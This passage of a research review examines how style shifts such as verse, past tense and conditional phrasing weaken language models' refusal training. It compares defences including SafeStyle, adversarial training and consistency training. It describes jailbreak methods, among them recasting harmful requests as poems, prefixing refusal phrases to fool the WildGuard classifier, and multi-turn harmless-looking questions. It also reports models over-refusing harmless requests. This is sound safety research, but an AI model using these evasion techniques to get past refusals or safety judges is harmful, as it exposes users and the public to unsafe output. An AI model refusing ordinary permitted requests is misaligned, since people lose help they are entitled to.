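| First words of answers protected | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 |

The benefit of matching the style is clearest for poems, where the ASR still rose by 16.6 points with safety examples in their original wording but fell slightly with SafeStyle. For lists, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as SafeStyle. For Shakespearean English, SafeStyle lowered the ASR far below its level before fine-tuning, so it can also repair a weakness the model already had.

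The researchers repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 12B and added two general fine-tuning sets, which made 24 combinations of model and data. SafeStyle ranked first for safety in 23 of them, for an average rank of 1.042. It came second on Gemma 3 12B fine-tuned on code, where adding safety instructions worked slightly better.

To measure usefulness, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the models' answers to harmless instructions in the training style with its own, correcting for length. For poems, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose by 16.6 points with SafeStyle and 16.8 without any defence. For legal documents, it rose by 16.4 and 19.7 points. SafeStyle ranked fourth of the seven options for usefulness overall, and protecting the first words of answers ranked last. Adding more than 50 safety examples lowered the ASR further but made the model less useful.

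This comparison also partly checks for over-refusal, because a model that refused every poem would lose nearly every time. But the comparison would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless poems about medicines, weapons or crime.

### When there are too many styles to list

SafeStyle works best when a developer knows which style the fine-tuning data contain. For general datasets, Xiao and colleagues extracted style patterns automatically and had GPT-4o work some of the most frequent word pairs into the 50 safety examples. One of these datasets was Dolly, a varied collection of about 15,000 instructions. Without a defence, fine-tuning on Dolly raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B by 41.6 points. The ASR fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle, so matching the wording added very little.

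Ordinary safety examples worked nearly as well as SafeStyle on styles outside the training data. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on news stories, its average ASR over six styles fell by 1.0 point with ordinary examples and by 1.6 with SafeStyle. This average comes from the same results as the puzzling figures for legal documents, so the small difference deserves little weight.

Klerings and colleagues tested what happens when safety examples have to cover several forms at once. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with no earlier safety training and trained it on a general dataset in which 1% of the examples concerned safety. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with ten tries per harmful request.

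| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Action expressed as a noun | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question in the present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question in the past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question in the future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
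| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety examples written only as commands protected the model well against harmful requests phrased as commands or statements, but hardly at all against those phrased as conditionals. Mixing the forms of the safety examples lowered the average attack success rate across the eight forms from 41% to 12%. These results are stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled the safety data from the start.

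Klerings and colleagues report that the worst case fell from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for conditionals. After the change, commands had the highest attack success rate, at 23%. The mixed set contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while most of the harmless instructions were still commands. Spreading a limited number of safety examples over more forms can therefore make a model vulnerable again to a form that the original examples had protected it against.

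The problem grows when styles combine. Ten genres, five registers and three tenses make 150 combinations, three times the number of safety examples in SafeStyle. A developer may not need examples of every combination, because refusals in one style can protect a model in others, but there is too little evidence so far to predict which styles will benefit. Klerings and colleagues doubt that any dataset can be free of every misleading cue and suggest teaching safety earlier in training or restricting which internal signals can influence refusal.

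### Harmless wording that triggers refusal

Fine-tuning can also create the opposite error, in which a model refuses harmless requests. A harmful training request usually contains harmless parts. For example, someone who wants help with a misleading advertisement may ask how to make a video. If a model learns to refuse the whole request, it may start refusing harmless requests about videos.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful purpose from training requests and keep the rest, and they call the harmless remainders refusal triggers. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels, each further from the original wording and content than the last.

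During fine-tuning, the researchers varied the weight α given to refusing harmful requests relative to answering harmless ones:

total loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests

The test model was a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to remove most of its refusals.

| Harmless requests | Refused before fine-tuning | Refused after, α = 0.2 | Refused after, α = 1 |
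|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1, same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2, one detail removed | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3, several details removed | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The results for α = 1 are unsurprising because the model was trained only on refusals. The results for α = 0.2 are more informative. The model refused fewer requests as they became less like the training requests, but still refused 45% at the third level. The refusal rate barely fell when only the wording changed, so the triggers seem to depend more on content than on style.

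Xue and colleagues then trained the model on harmless requests based on the triggers, paired with ordinary answers. These 248 examples replaced about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmless requests fell from 96% to 56%, still far above the 10% before safety training. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 3% on JailbreakBench's harmful requests and from 1.4% to 8.0% on SORRY-Bench.

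The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the new examples. The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that its training had gone badly wrong. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, neither version refused any mathematics problems. The new examples still reduced refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but they also raised the ASR on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%. The researchers measured both rates by searching for typical refusal phrases, so an irrelevant answer to a harmful request counted as a successful attack.

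One bias in the training data can make a model both answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a model that answers questions about images. In its safety data, more than 80% of the harmless questions began with the same word, while another opening word occurred only in harmful requests. Rewriting harmful requests to begin with the word common in harmless questions raised the attack success rate from almost zero to 29% with one try, and to nearly 90% with many. Adding the word found only in harmful requests to harmless questions made the model refuse them.

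### A similar shortcut in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers used as filters and judges can also learn to rely on wording that usually goes with one label. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the training data of the classifier WildGuard and found 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful".

The researchers then put a short refusal phrase in front of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the answers. It had labelled only 67.4% of them as harmful before, so the phrase reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Unrelated or neutral sentences changed only 0.7% of the verdicts. Two other classifiers, trained on a wider variety of safe answers, changed about 5% of their verdicts after a refusal phrase, close to their rates with unrelated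 or neutral sentences.

This experiment changed the wording of answers, not the style of requests. It still matters for style research because Klerings and colleagues used WildGuard as their judge. When they checked 120 answers, WildGuard's label differed from the human label in ten cases, and in nine of these WildGuard labelled the answer a refusal while the person labelled it compliance. Their attack success rates may therefore be too low. Their comparison between sentence forms would also be distorted if some forms led to more answers that apologise and then comply.

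### Why a style test needs harmless requests

A test can miss a lot if it doesn't include harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones. For example, suppose three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in verse, and each model gives an unsafe answer to every harmful request it does not refuse.

| Model | Harmful poems refused | ASR in verse | Harmless poems refused | Difference in refusal rates |
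|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 points |
| B | 85 | 15% | 5 | 80 points |
| C | 40 | 60% | 3 | 37 points |

Model A has the lowest ASR and would look the most robust in a test with only harmful requests. But it refuses every poem, so its refusals provide no evidence that it can recognise a harmful one. Model B gives some unsafe answers but is much better at telling harmful poems from harmless ones.

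The results for Gemma 2 2B in *Mood Matters* show a milder version of this problem. The model answered 2 of 100 harmful requests written as statements and 24 of 100 written as conditionals, which makes it look much safer with statements. But it also refused 30 of 100 harmless requests written as statements and only 8 of 100 written as conditionals. For both forms, the refusal rate was 68 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Much of the apparent safety with statements therefore came from a greater tendency to refuse them, whether or not they were harmful.

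Measured over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests are tested. Klerings and colleagues deliberately used ones that resemble harmful requests. When they gave three other models 60 everyday requests written as commands, the models refused almost none, so a test with only everyday requests would have missed the over-refusal.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tests another kind of shift, in which a request is placed inside a fictional scenario. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and tests both with and without the scenario. A test of verse could use the same design, with each request written in both prose and verse. The harmless counterpart of a poem about poisoning someone would then be a poem about storing poisons safely, since a poem about boiling an egg would be too easy to tell apart.

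## Adversarial training and the requests it does not cover

Adding refusals in a missing style only works if a developer knows which style is missing. Adversarial training doesn't require this knowledge, because an automated search finds inputs that make the model fail, and the developer then trains the model on them. In image classification, adversarial training did little to improve accuracy on new photographs, though it sometimes helped with artistic renditions. With language models, the search usually starts from a fixed set of harmful requests, so the training may not help with requests written very differently from those.

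### How adversarial training works on text

Adversarial training combines two nested problems. An inner search looks for the change to a request that makes the model behave worst, and an outer step adjusts the model to behave better on the changed request:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a harmful request, *y* for a harmful answer to it and δ for the change. The loss *L* is a number that is high when the model behaves badly.

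For an image, δ is a small change to the pixels. A word cannot be changed slightly in the same way, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "boil" to "fry", and trying out real words is slow. Newer methods therefore change the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). These numbers can change by any amount, and the gradients show which change raises the loss fastest. The changed numbers usually match no real word, so nobody could type the result. Researchers rely on the assumption that a model trained to resist these artificial inputs will also resist real ones.

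In Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, the loss compares the harmful answer with a refusal:

*L* = log *p*(harmful answer | *x* + δ) − log *p*(refusal | *x* + δ)

The search raises the loss and the training lowers it. In a simplified example, if a model gives the harmful answer with a probability of 0.1% and refuses with a probability of 90%, the loss is about −6.8. If the search finds a δ that raises the probability of the harmful answer to 20% and lowers that of refusal to 10%, the loss rises to about 0.7. Training then adjusts the model until refusal is again much more likely with that δ in place. The changed request does not have to keep its original meaning, because the aim is to prevent harmful answers whatever prompts them.

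A model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything, so the loss includes a further term to preserve the model's usefulness. This term penalises differences between the next-token probabilities of the new and original models on ordinary conversations. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, measured the effect of a similar term in one round of their own training method. Llama 3 8B answered 75.6% of the 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests in XSTest when trained with the term, and none when trained without it.

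### Search errors and coverage errors

Let ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) be the loss under the worst possible change to a request. Hu and colleagues distinguish between the average of ℓ over all the requests that exist and its average over the training set:

*R*_pop(θ) = average of ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) over the distribution *q*

*R*_emp(θ) = average of ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) over the training set

The population robust risk, *R*_pop, is what a developer wants to reduce. The distribution *q* describes how often requests and harmful answers occur together in natural language. The empirical robust risk, *R*_emp, is the version a developer can try to compute. In practice even that is out of reach, because the search may miss the worst change. If *R*_found is the average loss for the changes it does find, the definitions give

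*R*_pop − *R*_found = (*R*_pop − *R*_emp) + (*R*_emp − *R*_found)

The first bracket is the error from incomplete coverage of the requests that exist. The second is the error from an imperfect search near the training requests.

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work has concentrated on the search for the most damaging change to each training request and neglected which requests the training set covers. Suppose a model must refuse all questions about boiling eggs but has trained only on "How long should I boil an egg?" A weak search might miss the most damaging change to that question's embeddings. A perfect search would find it, but the training set would still lack "How did people boil eggs?" and any request on the subject written as a poem.

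They call a request data-specific if it is likely to occur with a harmful answer in natural text. Because models learn from much of the same text, such a request should work on many of them. A model-specific request, such as a string of characters optimised against a particular model, is likely to draw a harmful answer from that model but unlikely to occur with one in natural text.

This distinction resembles the one between unoptimised shifts and optimised attacks, but it concerns how common a request is rather than how someone found it. A search can find an ordinary question, and someone can rewrite a request as a medieval theological debate without a search, though such requests must be rare in natural text.

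### Ordinary questions close to known ones

Training can fail to cover requests even when their style is ordinary. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For each request, they had language models write about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions, which could include details missing from the original. They did not ask for jailbreaks or use the tested models' answers to improve the questions. The questions were therefore deliberately varied but not optimised against the tested models. However, the related questions change the content as well as the wording.

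The table shows the share of the 100 original requests for which enough versions got an answer that GPT-4o mini judged unsafe. The last column gives the average share of the related questions that got such an answer.

| Model | Original, 1 try | Original, 100 tries | At least 1 of 1,000 paraphrases | At least 1 of 1,000 related questions | At least 10 of 1,000 related questions | Related questions, average |
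|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 67% | 89% | 68% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 53% | 91% | 50% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 3% | 68% | 89% | 68% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 40% | 92% | 99% | 89% | 12.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 50% | 88% | 96% | 76% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 70% | 91% | 97% | 79% | 9.5% |

GPT-4o's average-case attack success rate (ASR) on related questions was 3.6%. Its worst-case ASR, the share of original requests for which at least one of 1,000 related questions got an unsafe answer, was 89%. The worst-case ASR is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.3% of safe answers, each independently, a perfectly safe model would fail on 95% of the original requests. Counting a request as a failure only when at least ten answers are judged unsafe nearly removes this problem, and GPT-4o still failed on 68% of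 requests under that rule.

Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the first three models had seen the JailbreakBench requests in training, which would explain why the models refused the originals so reliably. This fits a coverage gap, but the developers have not published the data needed to check their suspicion. The related questions vary in how closely they resemble the original requests. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR fell as the researchers required greater similarity, to about 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7, where 1 is the maximum.

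Defences that rely on the odd wording of optimised attacks did little against these questions. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers tested three defences that remove unknown words, substitute synonyms or make random changes to the request. The defences cut the ASR of a leading optimised attack from 93% to 4–11%, but cut that of the related questions only from 95% to 82–88%.

### Training on a wider range of requests

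Hu and colleagues designed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to reduce both errors. It draws varied training requests from a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. It then runs the usual search for embedding changes on each request.

A theorem describes how well the sampled requests can stand in for real ones. Let *R*_diff be the robust risk on requests from the diffusion model. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of requests. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, and the distance between real and sampled requests for a given harmful answer is at most ε on average, then

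|*R*_pop − *R*_diff| ≤ 2*M*ε

The bound follows from the worst case, in which a share ε of the probability moves from requests with the lowest loss, −*M*, to requests with the highest, *M*. This raises the average loss by 2*M*ε. Averaging over the harmful answers keeps the change within the same bound.

The assumption about ε is hard to check because nobody knows the true distribution of requests. Researchers have only samples of it, and two modest samples of long texts would have almost none in common even if they came from the same distribution. Hu and colleagues show that their sampled requests are varied and often work on several models, but these results do not give a value for ε.

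Even a small ε would not protect every style. Suppose past-tense questions make up 1% of the requests that go with harmful answers, and the diffusion model never produces them but is otherwise perfect. Then ε is 0.01, and the theorem limits the error in the average loss to 0.02*M*. The adversarially trained model could still fail on every past-tense question, because the theorem only limits an average over all requests. An attacker could choose to ask only past-tense questions.

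The training also departs from the theorem's setting. For each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, the researchers sampled 1,000 requests, tried them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that worked best. The selected requests no longer follow the diffusion model's distribution. Because the selection depends on the protected model's answers, the training set is also partly optimised against that model.

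### Results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

The main comparison includes four other defences. Continuous adversarial training changes embeddings but uses a fixed set of requests. Latent adversarial training changes activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers. MixAT combines embedding changes with attacks made of real text. Circuit breakers train a model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content.

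Hu and colleagues tested the models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. GCG optimises a string of characters, and PAIR has a second model revise the request over 20 rounds. The other tests used 1,000 random changes to spelling and capitalisation, 1,000 repetitions of the plain request, and 1,024 requests from the diffusion model. A model failed on a request if any attempt produced an unsafe answer. The last column shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

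| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Random alterations | Plain repetitions | Diffusion requests | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
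| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT without embedding changes | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

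The results for DAT without embedding changes support the distinction between the two errors. It did well on diffusion requests but failed on 88% of the requests under random alterations. Continuous training had almost the opposite pattern, while full DAT did well on both kinds of request.

DAT's advantage over the other methods comes almost entirely from the diffusion requests. On Llama 3, GCG attacks succeeded more often against DAT than against continuous training, while PAIR attacks succeeded less often. The diffusion requests in the test concern different harmful behaviours from those in training, but they come from the same kind of sampling. The test therefore shows that DAT generalises to new topics when requests are produced this way, but not that it covers other ways of writing.

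The other defences may also have helped more against diffusion requests than the table suggests. With 1,024 tries, an average success rate of 0.2% per try could produce the 88% for continuous training. Hu and colleagues do not report average-case rates, so the size of the improvement on a typical diffusion request is unknown.

All the adversarially trained models refused about half or more of the harmless XSTest requests. DAT lowered the share that Qwen2.5 answered from 74.8% to 46.4%, 8 points lower than with continuous training. The circuit-breaker figure is not comparable because that model's training included XSTest. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell much less. With DAT, Llama 3 stayed at about 64% and Qwen2.5 fell from 78.9% to 77.3%.

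More varied training requests helped in a separate experiment on Llama 3, where raising the number of diffusion requests per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the ASR on diffusion requests from 54% to 22%. When the 16 least effective requests were used instead of the 16 most effective, the ASR was 61%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training needs data-specific requests. But they ranked the requests by their effect on the model under training, so the result could also mean that a model learns most from requests on which it currently fails, whether or not people would write them.

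The paper gives past-tense questions and translation as its main examples of the problem, but it doesn't test either of them or any literary style. Its claim to close the gap for such shifts is therefore an inference from the results on diffusion requests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues later retested the published DAT models. Their results were close to the original ones except for PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of the requests with Llama 3 (originally 8%) and 35% with Qwen2.5 (originally 0%). This raised the ASR over all attacks from 36% to 47% for Llama 3 and from 18% to 44% for Qwen2.5. PAIR revises requests in ordinary prose, so DAT still left many effective wordings uncovered.

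### Translated and code-styled requests

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested other forms of request more directly in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. They trained three models with several adversarial methods, including their own version of DAT, and gave them HarmBench requests in other languages and in the form of programming tasks. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, from StrongREJECT, a judge that rates how harmful an answer is. Unlike the ASR, the score also falls when unsafe answers become less detailed.

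| Model | Test | Original | Latent training | DAT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Other languages | 15.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Programming tasks | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Other languages | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Programming tasks | 22.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Other languages | 34.5 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Programming tasks | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

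Latent training and DAT lowered scores by more than half for other languages but by less than a fifth for programming tasks. DAT's more varied requests gave it almost no advantage over latent training on either test. This is evidence that diffusion samples do not generally close the gap, although Chen and colleagues used different training data from Hu and colleagues.

The new method varies the internal changes instead of the requests. Most latent training searches for one change that pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer. Chen and colleagues search for 512 changes at once, favoring those with strong effects that differ from one another. The model then learns to refuse under each change. In a comparison on Qwen2.5, the 64 most different changes worked as well as all 512, and both sets worked better than a single change.

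The training requests came from standard English datasets, so the large improvement on programming tasks suggests that adversarial training can protect a model against requests in a form it was not trained on. However, the programming tests also encode the request, so they change much more than its style. Chen and colleagues did not include harmless requests in the same forms. On another set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, their method raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 10.0% to 19.5%, compared with 27.4% for DAT.

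### Teaching a model to give the same answer

Consistency training starts from a different observation. A model often refuses a harmful request in plain words but answers it in a misleading frame, so its own response to the plain version can serve as the lesson. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used two copies of the same model. The student sees the altered request, *x*′, and writes an answer one token at a time. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees the plain request, *x*. For each token *y*ₜ of the answer, the training computes

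log *p*_student(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *x*′) − log *p*_teacher(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *x*)

A large value means that the altered request made a token much more likely, and training lowers that value. In an older version of consistency training, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote in advance, while the new version corrects the student's own answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b on 100 harmful requests and jailbreak versions of them produced by PAIR. On 100 other requests in the same format, the attack success rate fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The older version did about as well, with rates of 0%, 4% and 0%.

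The difference was larger when another model learned to attack each defended model. The average attack success rate was then 97% without a defence, about 5% with the older version and close to 0% with the new one. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the older version. The abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%, but the 5% agrees with the detailed results. The older version also reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability, while the new one preserved much more of that ability.

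This training teaches the model to respond consistently only across the kinds of wording in its training pairs. The held-out requests have new topics but the same jailbreak format, and the tests with the adaptive attacker do not cover ordinary styles either. Han and colleagues did not test verse, past tense or a change of register.

Adversarial self-distillation, the method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses a similar teacher and student but generates new attacks against the student in each round. It addresses a weakness of training on a fixed refusal, which teaches a model how to begin its answer but not how to recover once it has started to comply. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests from the DAT version of Qwen2.5, and 99.7% of the answers were identical. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, this model no longer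 refused directly and mostly produced broken text, while the self-distilled model still often refused.

The researchers prove that, from any given opening, the student's chance of going on to refuse differs from the teacher's by at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the KL divergence between their possible continuations. If *K* is 0.02, the two chances differ by at most 10 percentage points. If *K* is 2 or more, the bound is at least 100 percentage points, so it places no limit on the difference. The bound is useful only if the teacher itself would refuse. The training also only approximates *K*.

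On Qwen2.5 14B, self-distillation lowered the ASR over all attacks to 14%, compared with 44% for DAT in the same test. But the model answered only 31.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 50.0% for DAT and 84.0% for the original model. On Llama 3 8B, the ASR was 8% with self-distillation and 47% with DAT, and the two methods had a similar effect on harmless requests. The main test used only kinds of attacks that were also used in training, so this study did not test unseen styles either.

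Two other studies show that safety training can generalise better without covering more kinds of harmful requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B on conversations in which the model had become frustrated by rejection. Consistency training on the model's outputs raised its refusal rate on 179 requests from ClearHarm, a separate refusal test, from 49% to 87%. Ordinary instruction training raised the rate to 65%, so consistency does not explain all of the gain. Three versions of consistency training that matched internal representations instead of outputs lowered the rate to between 34% and 39%.

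In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard, and updated the reference model between stages. Compared with the usual random order, this lowered the share of harmful answers on other safety tests by an average of 13.6 percentage points, with almost no over-refusal. Those tests used different harmful requests but did not vary style in a controlled way.

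### How far the image finding holds

The weak effect of continuous and latent training on diffusion requests is the closest match to the image finding. R2D2's 98% attack success rate on past-tense requests also fits, although nobody tested the same model without adversarial training. But the image finding concerned average accuracy on new photographs. These figures are more like the tests on neighbouring video frames, because one successful attempt out of many counts as a failure, just as one mistake did in those tests.

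The results on translated requests do not fit the claim that adversarial training helps little with unoptimised shifts. The results on programming tasks suggest that the benefit depends on which changes the training covers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a similar dependence for images. Standard adversarial training sometimes made an image classifier less robust to new kinds of attack, while training on changes to its activations gave a better balance between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images.

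The image finding may plausibly hold for changes of register, tense and literary form, but existing studies have not tested this directly. They do not compare models' responses to matched requests in these styles before and after adversarial training, and they lack the reference group needed to calculate effective robustness.

Over-refusal makes the comparison with images even harder, because a language model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more of everything, while an image classifier cannot improve its accuracy by giving every picture the same label. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5 refused harmless XSTest requests of different types, with 25 requests per type. For figurative language, the refusal rate rose from 4% in the original model to 28% with DAT and 64% with self-distillation. For questions about historical events, it rose from 0% to 56% with DAT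 and 44% with self-distillation. A model trained this way might well refuse more harmful poems and past-tense questions, but it would also refuse many harmless requests that ask about history or use a metaphor.

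## Style shifts and optimised attacks compared

Adversarial training often protects a model better against optimised attacks than against fluent requests its training did not cover. How much this matters depends on how dangerous style changes are compared with the attacks developers already defend against. A style that weakens refusal slightly could still do more harm than a powerful attack if many people use it, if it works on most models, or if filters cannot recognise it.

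### How large the effects are

The closest published comparison uses AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark whose requests Bisconti and colleagues rewrote as verse. MLCommons also tests models on versions of its requests altered with known jailbreak techniques. In the MLCommons results, as the poetry study reproduces them, these alterations raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 20.11% to 39.93%. In the poetry study's own results, verse raised the ASR from 8.08% to 43.07%.

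| Kind of harm | Rise under MLCommons' jailbreaks, in points | Rise in verse, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 23.5 | 38.3 |
| Defamation | 23.3 | 36.1 |
| Non-violent crimes | 22.3 | 39.4 |
| Intellectual property | 22.3 | 36.2 |
| Privacy | 21.3 | 44.7 |
| Specialised advice | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 20.0 | 34.9 |
| Violent crimes | 19.3 | 37.6 |
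| Child sexual exploitation | 18.2 | 30.7 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 15.3 | 28.5 |
| Sexual content | 6.4 | 24.6 |

Verse had a larger effect than MLCommons' jailbreaks in all twelve categories. The same three categories rose least in both tests, but the two rankings otherwise agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.55 calculated from these figures. Hate, for example, rose most under the jailbreaks but ranked ninth in verse.

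The comparison is rough because the plain requests had an ASR of 20.11% in one test and 8.08% in the other, so the evaluators, the models or both must have differed a great deal. MLCommons uses its own evaluation system, and outsiders cannot fully reproduce its thresholds. Bisconti and colleagues take their lower starting figure of 8.08% as a sign of cautious labelling, but safer models could also produce it.

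Differences in judging alone could account for the whole gap. If a judge catches a share *t* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, both before and after the change, then

measured rise = (*t* − *f*) × true rise

If the true rates were 8.08% and 43.07% in both tests, an evaluator that caught 72% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 15.5% of safe ones would report 20.1% and 39.8%, very close to MLCommons' result. There is no evidence that MLCommons' evaluator makes this many mistakes, but the example shows why the two rises are not enough to determine which method is stronger.

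The choice of models also matters, since the effect of verse on individual models ranged from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 67.9. MLCommons' jailbreaks apply fixed techniques without adjusting each request to the model under test, so they are closer to constructed shifts with a hostile purpose than to optimised attacks in the strict sense.

With enough attempts, a search can succeed more often than verse did in either test. Hu and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random alterations of each request and got an unsafe answer from the original Llama 3 8B for 99% of requests, whereas the poetry study sent each poem once. No published test seems to have compared verse with an optimised attack using the same models, judge and number of attempts.

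### Whether an attack works on other models

Hu and colleagues created attacks against Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B, Zephyr 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Requests sampled from a diffusion language model transferred much better than randomly altered requests or strings optimised with gradients. The paper's text gives this ranking but no percentages.

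Luck could explain part of the advantage over random alterations. Each altered request got a single, randomly sampled answer, so some that succeeded might have failed if sent to the same model again. Resending the successful requests to Llama 3 8B would have provided a baseline. Greater strength on the original model does not explain the advantage, since both methods succeeded on nearly all requests there.

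The choice of targets may also exaggerate the advantage of diffusion samples over optimised strings, because the two defended versions of Llama 3 8B resist the strings well but have little protection against the samples.

Hu and colleagues expected this order because models learn common ways of asking for something harmful from much of the same text. But refusal training differs between developers, and the results for the machine-written poems show the effect of both. The rewriting model had no feedback from the models under test, yet the poems raised the ASR of 24 of the 25 models, ten of them by more than 50 points. The ASR of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed by less than two points.

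Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, also found that fluent requests work on many models. They studied conversations made up of harmless-looking questions related to a harmful goal. These conversations had an ASR between 60.0% and 85.5% on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The ASR of gradient-optimised strings ranged from 55.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on o1-preview. Transfer doesn't explain the whole difference, because the conversations also had more chances to succeed. Each goal got three conversations of up to five questions, and the questions could change in response to the model's answers.

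### What filters can recognise

Optimised strings are often easy to detect because they look nothing like ordinary text. A filter can measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens))

A text whose tokens have a typical probability of 5% has a perplexity of 20, and one whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.02% has a perplexity of 5,000. A filter that blocks everything above 1,000 would block only the second. Few people have a good reason to send a long string of unrelated characters, so blocking such strings causes little over-refusal.

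A harmful question in the past tense can have the same perplexity as a question from a history student. Verse may be less predictable than news prose, but a perplexity threshold low enough to catch harmful poems would also block many harmless ones. A simple classifier can detect the style directly, but that would not help much either. If ten poems in 10,000 are harmful, blocking all verse would stop those ten and 9,990 harmless poems.

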